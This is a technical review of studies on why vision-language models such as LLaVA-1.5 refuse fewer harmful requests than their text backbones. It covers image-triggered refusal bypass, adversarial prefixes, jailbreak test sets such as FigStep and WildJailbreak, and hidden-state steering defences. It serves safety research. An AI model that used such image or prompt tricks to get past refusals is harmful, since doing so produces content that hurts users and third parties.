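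Llama-Guard also makes mistakes. It rated as safe a fake product review that LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote on request, and it flagged about 11 of Llama-2-Chat's AdvBench answers although all of them contained a refusal phrase. Zong and colleagues relied mainly on the phrase count because Llama-Guard misses harmful answers. The evidence for a weight effect is good under both scoring methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2, but weaker for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

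### Harmful examples in the tuning data

The tuning data was not entirely benign. Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training data, and it flagged 247 of the 665,000 examples (about 0.04%) as unsafe. They think the true number is higher because the classifier misses some. They also found unsafe examples in MiniGPT-v2's data.

The flagged examples include erotic role-play, insults aimed at religions and public figures, a Serbian-language song about drugs, and prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. Some are text-only conversations and others are questions about images. Some are less serious than others, such as one in which the user asks whether a person in a picture is naked and the answer is "Yes".

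Even a few hundred harmful examples might teach a model to comply, so the first comparison cannot show what benign tuning does. Zong and colleagues therefore retrained LLaVA-1.5 without the flagged examples, both by full tuning and with LoRA. The XSTest column below shows how much of the rise over Vicuna survived the cleaning:

| Version | AdvBench, original data | AdvBench, cleaned | XSTest harmful, original data | XSTest harmful, cleaned | XSTest rise that survived |
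|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full | 6.45 | 5.77 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 13.0 of 17.0 points (76%) |
| 7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 5.96 | 31.0 | 21.5 | 12.0 of 21.5 points (56%) |
| 13B, full | 2.12 | 1.73 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 of 4.5 points (22%) |
| 13B, LoRA | 4.42 | 0.96 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 of 9.0 points (56%) |

All four cleaned models still answered more harmful prompts than Vicuna. Zong and colleagues conclude that harmful data contributed significantly to the loss and that removing it only partly restores safety. Lee, Kim and colleagues also found that safety on text-only prompts fell when they adapted a chat model on filtered data.

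The percentages in the last column are much less reliable than they look. With 200 prompts, one answer changes the rate by half a percentage point. Vicuna-13B answered 11 harmful XSTest prompts, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 20 and the cleaned version answered 13, so the 22% represents two of the nine additional answers. Three more answers from the cleaned model would have raised it to 56%. The same calculation on AdvBench gives 78% for this model and 14% for the 13B LoRA version.

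The 7B result is more secure. If we treat the prompts as a random sample and the models' answers as independent, the cleaned model's 13-point rise over Vicuna has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 20 points. The 4-point benefit of cleaning has an interval of roughly −4 to 12 points, which includes zero. All the models saw the same prompts, so the true intervals are probably narrower, but calculating them would require knowing which prompts each model answered. The cleaned model's weights are public as VLGuard's *llava-v1.5-7b-Clean*, so anyone can repeat the test with more prompts.

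Even with more prompts, the comparison would lack a control model retrained on the original data in the same way as the models trained on the cleaned data. Zong and colleagues trained the latter themselves, but for the original data they used weights released by LLaVA's developers. Any difference between the two training set-ups, including chance, therefore counts as an effect of cleaning. Chance effects can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports harmful-response rates ranging from 73% to 82%, in the most extreme case, across five runs of tuning a small Llama model on Dolly that differed only in random seed. Part of that spread came from randomly sampled answers, which Zong and colleagues avoided.

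The phrase count fell after cleaning in all four versions and on all three sets of harmful prompts, which is evidence of a real benefit. Llama-Guard's scores are less consistent. For the fully tuned 7B model, they fell from 11.0% to 8.0% on XSTest but rose from 6.9% to 9.4% on AdvBench.

In a later study, cleaning the training data brought almost no benefit. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, filtered both stages of LLaVA-1.5's training data with a newer Llama-Guard that also processes images, then tested the retrained models on harmful prompts with images. On VLGuard, a safety dataset that Zong and colleagues built after their text-only analysis, the rate went from 64.3% to 65.7% at 7B and from 68.1% to 67.7% at 13B. On FigStep, the 7B model stayed at 62%. Zong and colleagues' own cleaned 7B model had improved on FigStep, from 88.8% to 72.6% by Llama-Guard's scoring, so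 the two papers disagree even on the same kind of attack. Their filters and judges differ, and neither result directly measures the effect of cleaning on text-only prompts.

*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) offers a version of LLaVA's first-stage data with toxic material removed. Filtering at this stage should matter less for text-only results, because the captions can influence the backbone only indirectly, through the projector.

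### LoRA did more damage than full tuning

Before cleaning, the LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5 answered more harmful requests than the fully tuned ones on every test, by 2 to 8 points. This is surprising because LoRA changes far fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data and so learned more from the few harmful examples.

The results from the cleaned models give this explanation some support. Without the flagged examples, the gap at 7B almost closed. The LoRA version answered 5.96% of AdvBench requests and the fully tuned version 5.77%, while on XSTest the LoRA version was one point lower. At 13B, LoRA was slightly safer on AdvBench but still 4 points worse on XSTest. Llama-Guard's scores also show the XSTest gap closing at both sizes.

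Learning rate could also explain the gap. LLaVA's usual LoRA recipe uses a rate of 0.0002, ten times the rate for full tuning. LoRA generally needs a higher rate, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the LoRA runs may still have moved the model further from Vicuna. If learning rate alone caused the gap, it should have remained after retraining on the cleaned data, provided that the retraining kept the same settings. The closing gap therefore favours the explanation based on harmful data, though the same control is still missing.

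### Text-only conversations in the visual tuning data

Even with perfectly clean data, the text-only comparison would not measure the effect of tuning on images alone, because LLaVA-1.5's mixture includes about 40,000 text-only ShareGPT conversations. These make up 6% of the examples but a larger share of the training text, since they tend to be longer than the conversations about images.

Liu and colleagues filled each training batch with either text-only or image examples. With 128 examples per batch, roughly 310 of the 5,200 updates used ShareGPT data. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca run, which weakened Llama-2-Chat's refusals, used not many more updates, with the same batch size and learning rate. The text in LLaVA-1.5's mixture might therefore be enough on its own to weaken refusals.

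The ShareGPT text may also do less damage because much of it was probably familiar to Vicuna, which had already been trained on about 150,000 ShareGPT conversations. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuning a model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions did much less harm than tuning it on the original answers. ShareGPT may even help preserve refusals. Vicuna had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it presumably learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies in this collection, and some of those replies may be among the 40,000.

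Chen, Zhu and colleagues added text to MiniGPT-v2's training for a different reason. They found that long training on vision tasks can weaken a model's conversational ability, so in the third stage they included Unnatural Instructions, a text-only dataset written largely by a language model. This text probably resembled Llama-2-Chat's earlier training data less than ShareGPT resembled Vicuna's.

Such mixtures are common. *MM1* (2024) included a small amount of text-only data to improve the model's handling of written instructions. *NVLM* (2024) used a larger text collection, including ShareGPT, to preserve the backbone's performance on text. It reports that earlier open models were also trained on text but still got markedly worse at text tasks, and it attributes its better result to the quality of its data. The text in a mixture may therefore reduce or increase the weight effect, depending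 on what it contains.

Separating the two influences would take at least two more versions of LLaVA-1.5, one tuned only on the image examples and one only on the ShareGPT conversations, both tested on text.

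## LLaVA tested with an image, a blank image and no image

Zong and colleagues removed the image to isolate the effect of the weights. Most people use a VLM with an image, though, and several studies have compared VLMs used this way with the chat models they were built from. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, found that three VLMs gave more harmful responses than their chat models. They attribute this to visual instruction tuning, which they think makes the backbone lose its learned refusals.

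The study compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. Each model received 40 questions, five from each of eight areas that usage policies prohibit, such as fraud and privacy violations. It received each question once alone and once after each of four adversarial prefixes, which are texts known to make ChatGPT break its rules. The VLMs received each of these prompts twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a plain white one. This produced 200 responses from each chat model and 400 from each VLM, or 1,800 in total.

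The researchers labelled all the responses themselves as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable, and dropped the 38 in the last group. On a subset of 100 responses, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. By the usual guideline, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

LLaVA's harmful-response rate was 27.5 percentage points higher than Vicuna's with the adversarial prefixes and 6 points higher without them. With 40 questions, 6 points is two or three answers, so that difference could easily come from chance or disagreements over labels. The other two VLMs also gave more harmful responses than their chat models, though fewer than LLaVA did. The Qwen pair may not be a true before-and-after comparison, because the developers of Qwen-VL-Chat started from Qwen, and Qwen-Chat is a separately tuned version of Qwen.

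Every VLM trial included an image and no chat-model trial did, so the 27.5-point rise is another diagonal comparison and cannot show how much of the increase comes from tuning. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used the white image to imitate text-only use, but it still adds hundreds of image vectors to the input. They note that they did not try removing the image completely.

Their explanation could still be right. Zong and colleagues gave the same pair of 13B models text-only prompts telling them to begin their answers with a compliant phrase, and LLaVA's rate of answering harmful requests was 24 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. A rise of about that size under adversarial prompts can therefore come from the weights alone. But the prompts and scoring differed between the two tests, so we can't subtract one figure from the other.

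### Five inputs and one set of weights

Researchers at the University of California, Davis and Amazon held the weights fixed and changed only the input. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, they gave each VLM the same harmful questions in five forms. Besides the two LLaVA-1.5 models, they tested ShareGPT4V, a similar VLM that also has a Vicuna backbone. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was safe. These are the harmful-response rates in percent:

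| Test set and model | Original image | Blank image | Noisy image | Caption and question | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| VLSafe, ShareGPT4V | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| JailbreakLLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 | 4.85 | 12.73 |
| JailbreakLLMs, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 | 1.82 | 3.03 |
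| JailbreakLLMs, ShareGPT4V | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 | 8.33 | 10.23 |

On VLSafe, adding a blank image to the question raised the 7B model's rate by 55 points, and using the original photograph instead raised it by fewer than 5 more. The blank image raised the 13B model's rate more than the photograph did. Since VLSafe's photographs are harmless and its questions make sense without them, most of the effect must come from having image vectors in the input, whatever they depict. Describing the photograph in words had little effect, so the extra information isn't the cause. However, a caption is much shorter than the image's several hundred vectors, so this comparison does not rule out an effect of input length.

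The gap is smaller on JailbreakLLMs, a set of 330 prompts that people wrote to get around chatbots' safety rules, each paired with an ordinary photograph. The blank image added 11 to 14 points, partly because these prompts already worked better than VLSafe's on text alone. But the models also answered far fewer of them with an image than they did on VLSafe, which is odd for prompts designed to bypass refusals. This may be because such prompts often run to hundreds of words, so the image vectors make up a smaller share of the input than they do beside a one-sentence question.

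The choice of text baseline also matters more on this set. For the 7B model, the original image added 9 points over the question alone but 17 over the question with a caption, because the caption made the model refuse more often. Perhaps the harmless caption disrupted the adversarial prompt.

Two other groups have measured the blank-image effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, report a rise of 28 points on HADES, another set of harmful requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that a white image raised the rate of harmful responses from 37% to 76% on 100 harmful prompts. It changed 39 responses from safe to harmful and none from harmful to safe. So the effect is real, but its size ranges from 11 to 55 points depending on the requests and the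 judge.

### Why the text-only run is not the original backbone

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* describes the last two columns as results for the "LLM backbone" of each VLM, and its 2025 conference version keeps that label. The label is misleading because the researchers ran LLaVA itself, without an image, on weights that visual instruction tuning had already changed. They did not test the original backbone, Vicuna. In the notation used here, 1.91% is H(tuned, text), and the 55-point rise is an image effect on tuned weights.

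Vicuna's rate on the VLSafe text questions is missing, but it can't be lower than zero, so tuning can't have raised the rate on those questions by more than 1.91 points. The rise from Vicuna on text to LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original images is therefore at most 61.5 points, and 59.6 of those points appear only when LLaVA receives an image.

That limit applies only to VLSafe, whose questions are so openly harmful that LLaVA refuses nearly all of them without an image. LLaVA answered 37% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts without an image, so the weight effect on those prompts could be much larger. Zong and colleagues measured a 17-point weight effect for the same model on XSTest.

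### A shift in the hidden states

The Davis and Amazon researchers explain the image effect by a shift in the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes. They took the hidden state of the last input token, just before the model starts its answer, and reduced it to two dimensions. Inputs with images formed one cluster and inputs without images formed another. Adding even a blank image moved a question from the text cluster to the image cluster. In their view, Vicuna learned to refuse when the hidden states fall in the region that text occupies, and an image moves them outside it.

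If so, pushing the hidden state back should restore the refusals. Let h_o be the state for a question with its original image, h_c the state for the same question with a meaningless image, and h_t the state for the question alone. The difference h_t − h_c points from the image region towards the text region and does not depend on what the original picture shows. The corrected state is

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

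where α sets the strength of the correction, from no change at 0 to the full difference at 1. A later equation in the paper subtracts this difference instead of adding it, which would push the state further from text. This looks like a sign error, since the researchers explain the method as pulling the state back towards text.

The correction applies at every layer while the model is running and requires no training. It can use a separate difference for each question or a single direction for a whole dataset. On VLSafe, separate differences reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful-response rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, and a single direction reduced it to 5.41%. For the 13B model, the rate fell from 31.80% to 0.79% with separate differences and 4.95% with a single direction. A direction calculated from VLSafe also reduced the 7B model's rate on JailbreakLLMs from 21.52% to 6.06%, so the shift is not specific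 to one set of questions.

This is good evidence that the tuned model can still refuse these requests when an image is present, and that the shift helps to prevent refusal. The results on real photographs are a better test than those on blank images. If the original image is itself the meaningless one, h_o equals h_c, and with α = 1 the corrected state is h_t. The model then starts its answer from the state it would have had without an image, so its harmful-response rate should be close to the text-only rate almost by definition.

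Some of the improvement may also come from confusion. When the researchers showed the model a photograph of a skier and asked how someone could use skis to hurt people, the model with the full question-specific correction replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. That reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognised a harmful request. Doubling the strength of the single-direction correction produced an even less meaningful reply. Confusion probably isn't the main explanation, because the question-specific correction lowered the 7B model's scores on two tests of ordinary image questions by only about 2 points.

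Researchers disagree about how the shift affects the model's assessment of a request. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that an image makes harmful requests look safe to the model. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to separate safe from unsafe text requests. It was about 90% accurate on text, but when they replaced the captions in those requests with the images they described, it classified about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

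Wei and colleagues think the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. LLaVA's harmful answers often contained warnings about danger or illegality, and a classifier could separate the hidden states of harmful requests that the model answered from those of harmless requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that Zou and colleagues reached a different conclusion because Zou's evidence came mainly from requests whose harmful part was in the image, where the model may have missed it.

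Wei and colleagues also object that the Davis and Amazon correction removes the whole difference between image and text inputs without identifying which part causes the harmful answers. They isolate one part by taking the direction from the average state of refused requests to the average state of answered ones, and measuring how far an image moves each request along it. Images moved the harmful requests that LLaVA answered further than those it refused, and barely moved harmless requests. This measurement describes the shift more precisely, but like the other two studies, theirs compares inputs given to an already tuned VLM, so it can't show whether the shift was there before the tuning.

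### How tuning could cause the image effect

Fine-tuning could still be to blame, even though the weights are the same with and without the image and the model refuses almost everything on VLSafe without it. Zou and colleagues use similar evidence, small text-only losses, to argue against the view that VLMs forget their refusals during fine-tuning. Such evidence would rule out fine-tuning only if tuning weakened refusals equally for all inputs, and LLaVA's training data gives a reason to expect that it doesn't.

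About 625,000 of LLaVA-1.5's tuning examples included an image, and they were not designed to teach refusal. Image vectors were therefore a very reliable sign that the model should answer. The remaining examples were the ShareGPT conversations, which may have helped preserve refusals on text. A model trained on this data could learn to answer whenever it receives an image and still refuse on text, so a same-weights comparison would show a large image effect caused by the tuning.

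Two different histories could therefore lead to the same test results. The following harmful-response rates are invented:

| What causes the loss | Original weights, text | Original weights, image | Tuned weights, text | Tuned weights, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images bypass refusals without any tuning of the backbone | 2 | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| Tuning teaches the backbone to answer when an image is present | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60 |

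The 58-point image effect could have two explanations. Images may bypass refusals on their own, in which case freezing the backbone would prevent none of the loss. Or tuning may have trained the model to answer when given an image. Freezing the backbone would then prevent all of the loss, and the 58 points would be an interaction between tuned weights and image input. Tests of the finished VLM would show the same image effect in both cases, and comparing it with the original backbone on text would show no weight effect in either. Real models could fall anywhere between the two.

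The evidence from hidden states is consistent with either a learned habit of answering when an image is present or a shift the backbone had from the start. Both a blank picture and a photograph would trigger the habit, which would probably also separate image inputs from text inputs inside the model. Moving the hidden state back towards text would suppress the habit, just as it would undo the shift.

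Differences between VLMs offer some support for a learned response. In some models, adding a blank image strengthens refusals, which should not happen if the only problem were that refusals learned from text fail to extend to images. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound alarming by 28 to 32 percentage points. Adding the same number of tokens as text did not increase refusals, so input length does not explain the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful responses to 18 of 100 harmful requests without an image and to none with a blank one. In Mistral's Pixtral-12B, however, a blank image raised the harmful-response rate from 48% to 81%.

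A blank image affects many recent models much less than LLaVA, so the large effect on VLSafe is not typical of VLMs in general. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 472 harmful requests, with and without a blank image. Adding the image changed the refusal rate by less than 4 points in seven of them. The rate fell by 5.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.4 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and rose by 10 in Qwen3-VL-2B.

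The variation suggests that training influences how a model responds to the mere presence of an image, but it doesn't show which part of the training matters, because these models differ in their encoders, pre-training data and safety training as well as their visual tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen models and found that only the newest became much more likely to refuse harmless requests when given a blank image. They do not attribute the change to post-training, because the encoder and pre-training data had changed too. Stronger refusals in Qwen or Claude also don't show that LLaVA's weaker refusals were learned.

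Some evidence also suggests that tuning the backbone isn't necessary. Zou and colleagues found that images made harmful requests look safer in the hidden states of both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, whose developers froze the backbone. A shift in hidden states may not lead to a harmful answer, so the direct test is whether models with frozen backbones stop refusing harmful requests when they receive an image.

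Researchers could also test the explanation on LLaVA itself. They could save copies of the model throughout the second stage and ask each copy the same harmful questions with a blank image and with no image. If images bypass the original backbone's refusals, the gap in refusal rates should already be large before that stage begins. If the model learns from the tuning data to answer when an image is present, the gap should start small and grow during training.

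## Llama-2-Chat adapted on filtered data with some layers frozen

LLaVA's tuning data contains some harmful examples, which Zong and colleagues tried to remove, with mixed results. Lee, Kim and colleagues filtered the data more thoroughly before training their VLM, to make harmful examples a less plausible cause of any safety loss. In separate runs, they froze parts of the backbone to find out which weight changes reduce safety.

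They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and followed the two-stage LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Before training, they ran Llama-Guard-3, a newer version of Meta's safety classifier, on the questions and answers and an explicit-image detector on the images, and dropped any example that failed either check. The second stage made one pass through the data and ran for at least 10,000 steps of 64 examples, so at least 640,000 of the usual 665,000 examples must have remained, which means the filter removed less than 4%.

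Llama-Guard-3 also judged the answers. These are the harmful-response rates in percent, except for XSTest, where the figure is the share of harmless prompts refused:

| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | VLM made from it |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench (text) | 6.5 | 26.2 |
| WildJailbreak (text) | 10.9 | 58.1 |
| Text average | 10.4 | 54.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench (images) | – | 96.4 |
| SIUO (images) | – | 96.0 |
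| FigStep (images) | – | 97.6 |
| Image average | – | 96.2 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 68.0 | 19.6 |

The 44-point rise on text comes from the change in weights, provided the two models received the same chat template and system prompt. Leftover harmful data is an unlikely cause, because the classifier that flagged these answers had also filtered the training set.

The text average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, which must make up about 88% of it for the published averages to add up, presumably because it has more prompts. Its prompts disguise harmful requests, whereas SorryBench's are direct, such as a request for a message mocking a roommate. On SorryBench alone, the weight effect is about 20 points. The reliance on WildJailbreak is one reason the loss looks so much larger than in other studies of text-only prompts.

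General forgetting doesn't explain the rise. The model's average score on seven language tests, covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and other languages, was 51.4% both before and after visual tuning, and no score changed by more than 3 points. Most of the tests are multiple choice or need only a short answer, so they would not detect a decline in longer writing.

The fall in over-refusal suggests the model became more willing to answer in general, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Zong and colleagues found that the same backbone refused about 32% of the harmless XSTest prompts, less than half the 68% reported here. Different system prompts or scoring might account for the gap. In their main text, Lee and colleagues say they scored responses by keyword search, but in an appendix they say GPT-4 judged them.

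### Different requests with and without images

It is tempting to subtract the text average from the image average and attribute the remaining 41.8 points to images. But the two averages come from different requests:

96.2 − 54.4 = H(tuned, image; picture-based requests) − H(tuned, text; written requests)

In one FigStep example, the picture shows the heading "Methods to portray a particular race as inferior" above an empty numbered list. The text only asks the model to fill in the list, so the request is harmless without the picture. SIUO pairs images with questions that are harmless separately but harmful together. The text scores come from complete written requests, most of them disguised to get past refusals.

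The result of the subtraction therefore depends on which text test is used. It is 70 points with SorryBench and 38 with WildJailbreak, though the weights and images are the same. To measure the effect of an image, the researchers could have run the SorryBench requests again with a blank image.

Lee and colleagues tested the model every 400 steps during visual instruction tuning, and the text rate rose as training went on. But they did not ask the same questions with and without an image, so we can't tell from these checkpoints when the image effect arose. The first checkpoint also came rather late. By step 400 the model had been trained on 25,600 examples and had received about as many updates as in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca run, which was enough to weaken the same backbone's refusals.

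### The safety-layers hypothesis

If visual tuning damages refusals by changing the weights, the damage might be concentrated in one part of the network. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a band of consecutive middle layers lets a chat model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

They inserted harmless and harmful questions into a fixed template, so that every prompt ended with the same token. At each layer, they compared that token's hidden state across pairs of questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A harmless and a harmful question were about as similar as two harmless ones in the early layers, but less similar in the middle layers. This gap did not appear in the base versions of the models, which had not been through safety training.

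Li and colleagues looked for the edges of the band by multiplying the weights of several neighbouring layers by a constant and counting how many of 721 harmless but alarming questions the model then refused. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31, refused 169 without scaling. Scaling layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 raised the count to 297. Scaling layers 7 to 14 gave 268 refusals and scaling layers 5 to 14 gave 189, so they settled on layers 6 to 14.

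They then tuned the model on several thousand harmless text examples. Its harmful-response rate on AdvBench rose from 1.35% to 10.58% with full tuning, but only to 2.88% when they froze layers 6 to 14. Freezing these nine of the model's 32 layers prevented 83% of the rise.

The exact boundaries are less certain than this result suggests. Li and colleagues note that another group, which searched by removing layers from the model, found entirely different safety layers in Llama-2-Chat. A later experiment supports the importance of the middle layers more generally. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports using the hidden states of one layer at a time to select 1,000 Alpaca examples, then tuning Llama 3 on them. The examples selected with layer 13 raised the harmful-response rate most. Layer 13 is one layer above the band Li and colleagues identified in Llama 3, and the search began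 only at layer 11.

### Similarity before and after visual tuning

Lee and colleagues looked for damage to layers 6 to 14 by giving harmful questions to the original Llama-2-Chat and to the VLM at three points in its training. They compared the two models' hidden states at the last position, layer by layer. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Similarity fell as training continued, but the middle layers already differed noticeably at step 400.

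This is weak evidence that visual tuning targets safety layers. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, so a small change early in the network can grow through later layers even if their weights hardly change. The middle layers also changed less than the later ones. The last layers determine the next word, so they must differ somewhat when one model is about to refuse and the other is about to answer.

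The comparison also lacks harmless questions, so it can't show whether the shift is specific to safety. Tuning may have changed the hidden states just as much for a question about cooking. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) includes this control for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning. In layers 15 to 19, hidden states shifted 25 to 50% more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. That is evidence of a change specific to safety, but the model and the training were different, and those layers are outside the 6-to-14 band.

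### Three partial freezes

Freezing layers is a better test than comparing hidden states because it intervenes on the supposed cause. Lee and colleagues repeated the visual tuning three times, each time freezing a different part of the backbone and training the rest on the same data. Visual accuracy is the average score on three multiple-choice tests of image understanding, and all figures are percentages:

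| Layers frozen | Visual accuracy | Harmful responses, text | Harmful responses, images | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 |
| 0–5 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 |
| 6–14 | 65.2 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 |
| 15–31 | 48.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only setting that lowered the harmful-response rates, and it didn't reduce visual accuracy. Freezing layers 15 to 31 reduced accuracy by 16 points without making the model safer. The number of frozen layers can't explain this pattern, because freezing 17 layers at the top helped less than freezing nine in the middle.

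The first row should describe the VLM in the main results, which scored 54.4% on text, 96.2% on images and 19.6% on XSTest. The visual accuracy matches exactly, but the three safety scores are instead almost identical to those of a VLM that the same researchers built on Vicuna (58.7%, 97.3% and 25.3%). The row might come from a second Llama run, or someone may have copied figures from the wrong model. Lee and colleagues use 54.4% and 96.2% as the unfrozen baseline in the combined safety scores they plot for their models.

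Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the text rate against either baseline, by 17 points from 58.6% or by 13 points from 54.4%. This prevented 30 to 36% of the rise over the original Llama-2-Chat, far less than the 83% in Li and colleagues' text experiment. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because visual tuning used many more examples and the tests were different. The partly frozen VLM still wrote the message mocking a roommate and listed ways terrorists recruit people.

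The benefit on images was 5 or 6 points. Lee and colleagues call it modest and suggest that the backbone's safety knowledge mostly concerns text. However, a rate of 97% leaves little room to measure an improvement in percentage points. Freezing these layers cut the odds of a harmful answer more on images (by a factor of 3.3, or 2.4 with the lower baseline) than on text (2.0, or 1.7). The model still answered more than nine in ten of the image requests, so the protection has little practical value. But the result does not show that the preserved weights matter only for text.

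The experiment supports the idea that changes in the middle layers contribute to the loss. It is weaker evidence for the precise band, because nobody tried freezing a different set of nine layers that overlaps it, such as 9 to 17. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tuned models on harmful examples and found that freezing the published bands protected refusals no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Each row in the table also appears to rest on a single training run, so the 3-point rise from freezing the top layers, and perhaps even the 7-point rise from freezing the bottom ones, could be chance.

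Freezing layers 6 to 14 also doesn't keep their outputs fixed, because layers 0 to 5 can still change and pass them different inputs. A stricter test would freeze the token embeddings and all of layers 0 to 14. For any text-only prompt, the hidden state after layer 14 would then match Llama-2-Chat's, so any remaining safety loss on text would have to come from changes after that layer.

### The Vicuna replication

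Lee and colleagues repeated the adaptation with Vicuna-v1.5-7B as the backbone. The text rate rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, about as much as with Llama-2-Chat. Freezing the safety layers kept the text rate to 47.6% and lowered the image rate from 97.3% to 93.7%. Freezing helped with both backbones, but with Vicuna it prevented only about a quarter of the rise in the text rate.

Over-refusal hardly changed, however. The original Vicuna refused 27.3% of the harmless XSTest prompts and the VLM refused 25.3%, which is difficult to reconcile with a general drift towards compliance. Zong and colleagues found a similar rate for Vicuna, 26.0%, but a much lower one for the same type of VLM, 8.8%.

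It is also unclear whether the Vicuna VLM was trained on filtered data. All four of its published scores, including visual accuracy, are identical to those of the public LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose developers trained it on unfiltered data. If it is the public model, the comparison still measures how the weight changes affect safety on text inputs, but it doesn't confirm that training on filtered data causes the safety loss in a second backbone.

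### Safety examples during and after visual tuning

Lee and colleagues also tried to prevent or repair the damage with the VLGuard safety data. They either mixed it into the visual tuning data (joint tuning) or trained on it afterwards (sequential tuning). Separately, they trained a VLM based on Tulu-2, a relative of Llama-2-Chat that had been through supervised tuning but no reinforcement learning, on pairs of better and worse answers. One version used text-only pairs and another used pairs with images. All figures are percentages:

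| Model | Harmful responses, text | Harmful responses, images | XSTest, harmless prompts refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama VLM | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| With joint tuning | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| With sequential tuning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tulu-2 VLM | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| With text-only pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| With image pairs | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

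Joint tuning almost eliminated harmful answers on two image tests, with rates of 0% on FigStep and 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench. The rate was still 39.5% on SIUO, where the harm comes from combining an image and a question, and 44.8% on text. Training on VLGuard seems to have taught the model to refuse when the image itself looks harmful, which helps little when the image looks innocent or is missing.

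Text-only pairs had the opposite effect, lowering the text rate by 24 points and the image rate by less than 5. A VLM can evidently learn to refuse one type of input without learning to refuse the other. This makes it more plausible that visual tuning teaches a model to answer when an image is present. However, the image and text tests contain different requests, so part of the contrast may come from the kind of harm rather than the presence of an image.

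Sequential tuning worked on both, but it made the model refuse 73.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, about 5 percentage points more than the original Llama-2-Chat. Some refusals look formulaic. For example, when asked in a text-only test how terrorists recruit people, the model declined and then described a dangerous image.

The fall in visual accuracy is misleading too. The model's scores on two of the three tests fell by only 3 to 5 points, but its score on MME, where every question has two possible answers, fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Random guessing would get about half of those right, so the model must have refused the questions or answered in a form that the automatic scoring did not recognise. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that the model forgot some of what it had learned about images.

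The researchers' preferred remedy was to average the weights of two VLMs, the sequentially tuned one and another that they had trained further on ordinary conversations about images:

merged weights = 0.4 × safety-tuned weights + 0.6 × conversational weights

The merged model gave harmful responses to 0.3% of text requests and 0.7% of image requests, with a visual accuracy of 61.6%. They chose the value 0.4 by comparing scores on these same tests, which may make the result look better than it is. With Vicuna, the merged model was about as safe, but merging reduced visual accuracy from 61.1% to 49.4%. These results show that new weights can restore refusals even when an image is present, but not that the earlier change in weights caused the safety loss on images, because safety training could also correct a weakness that the original backbone already had.

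### The missing frozen and text-tuned models

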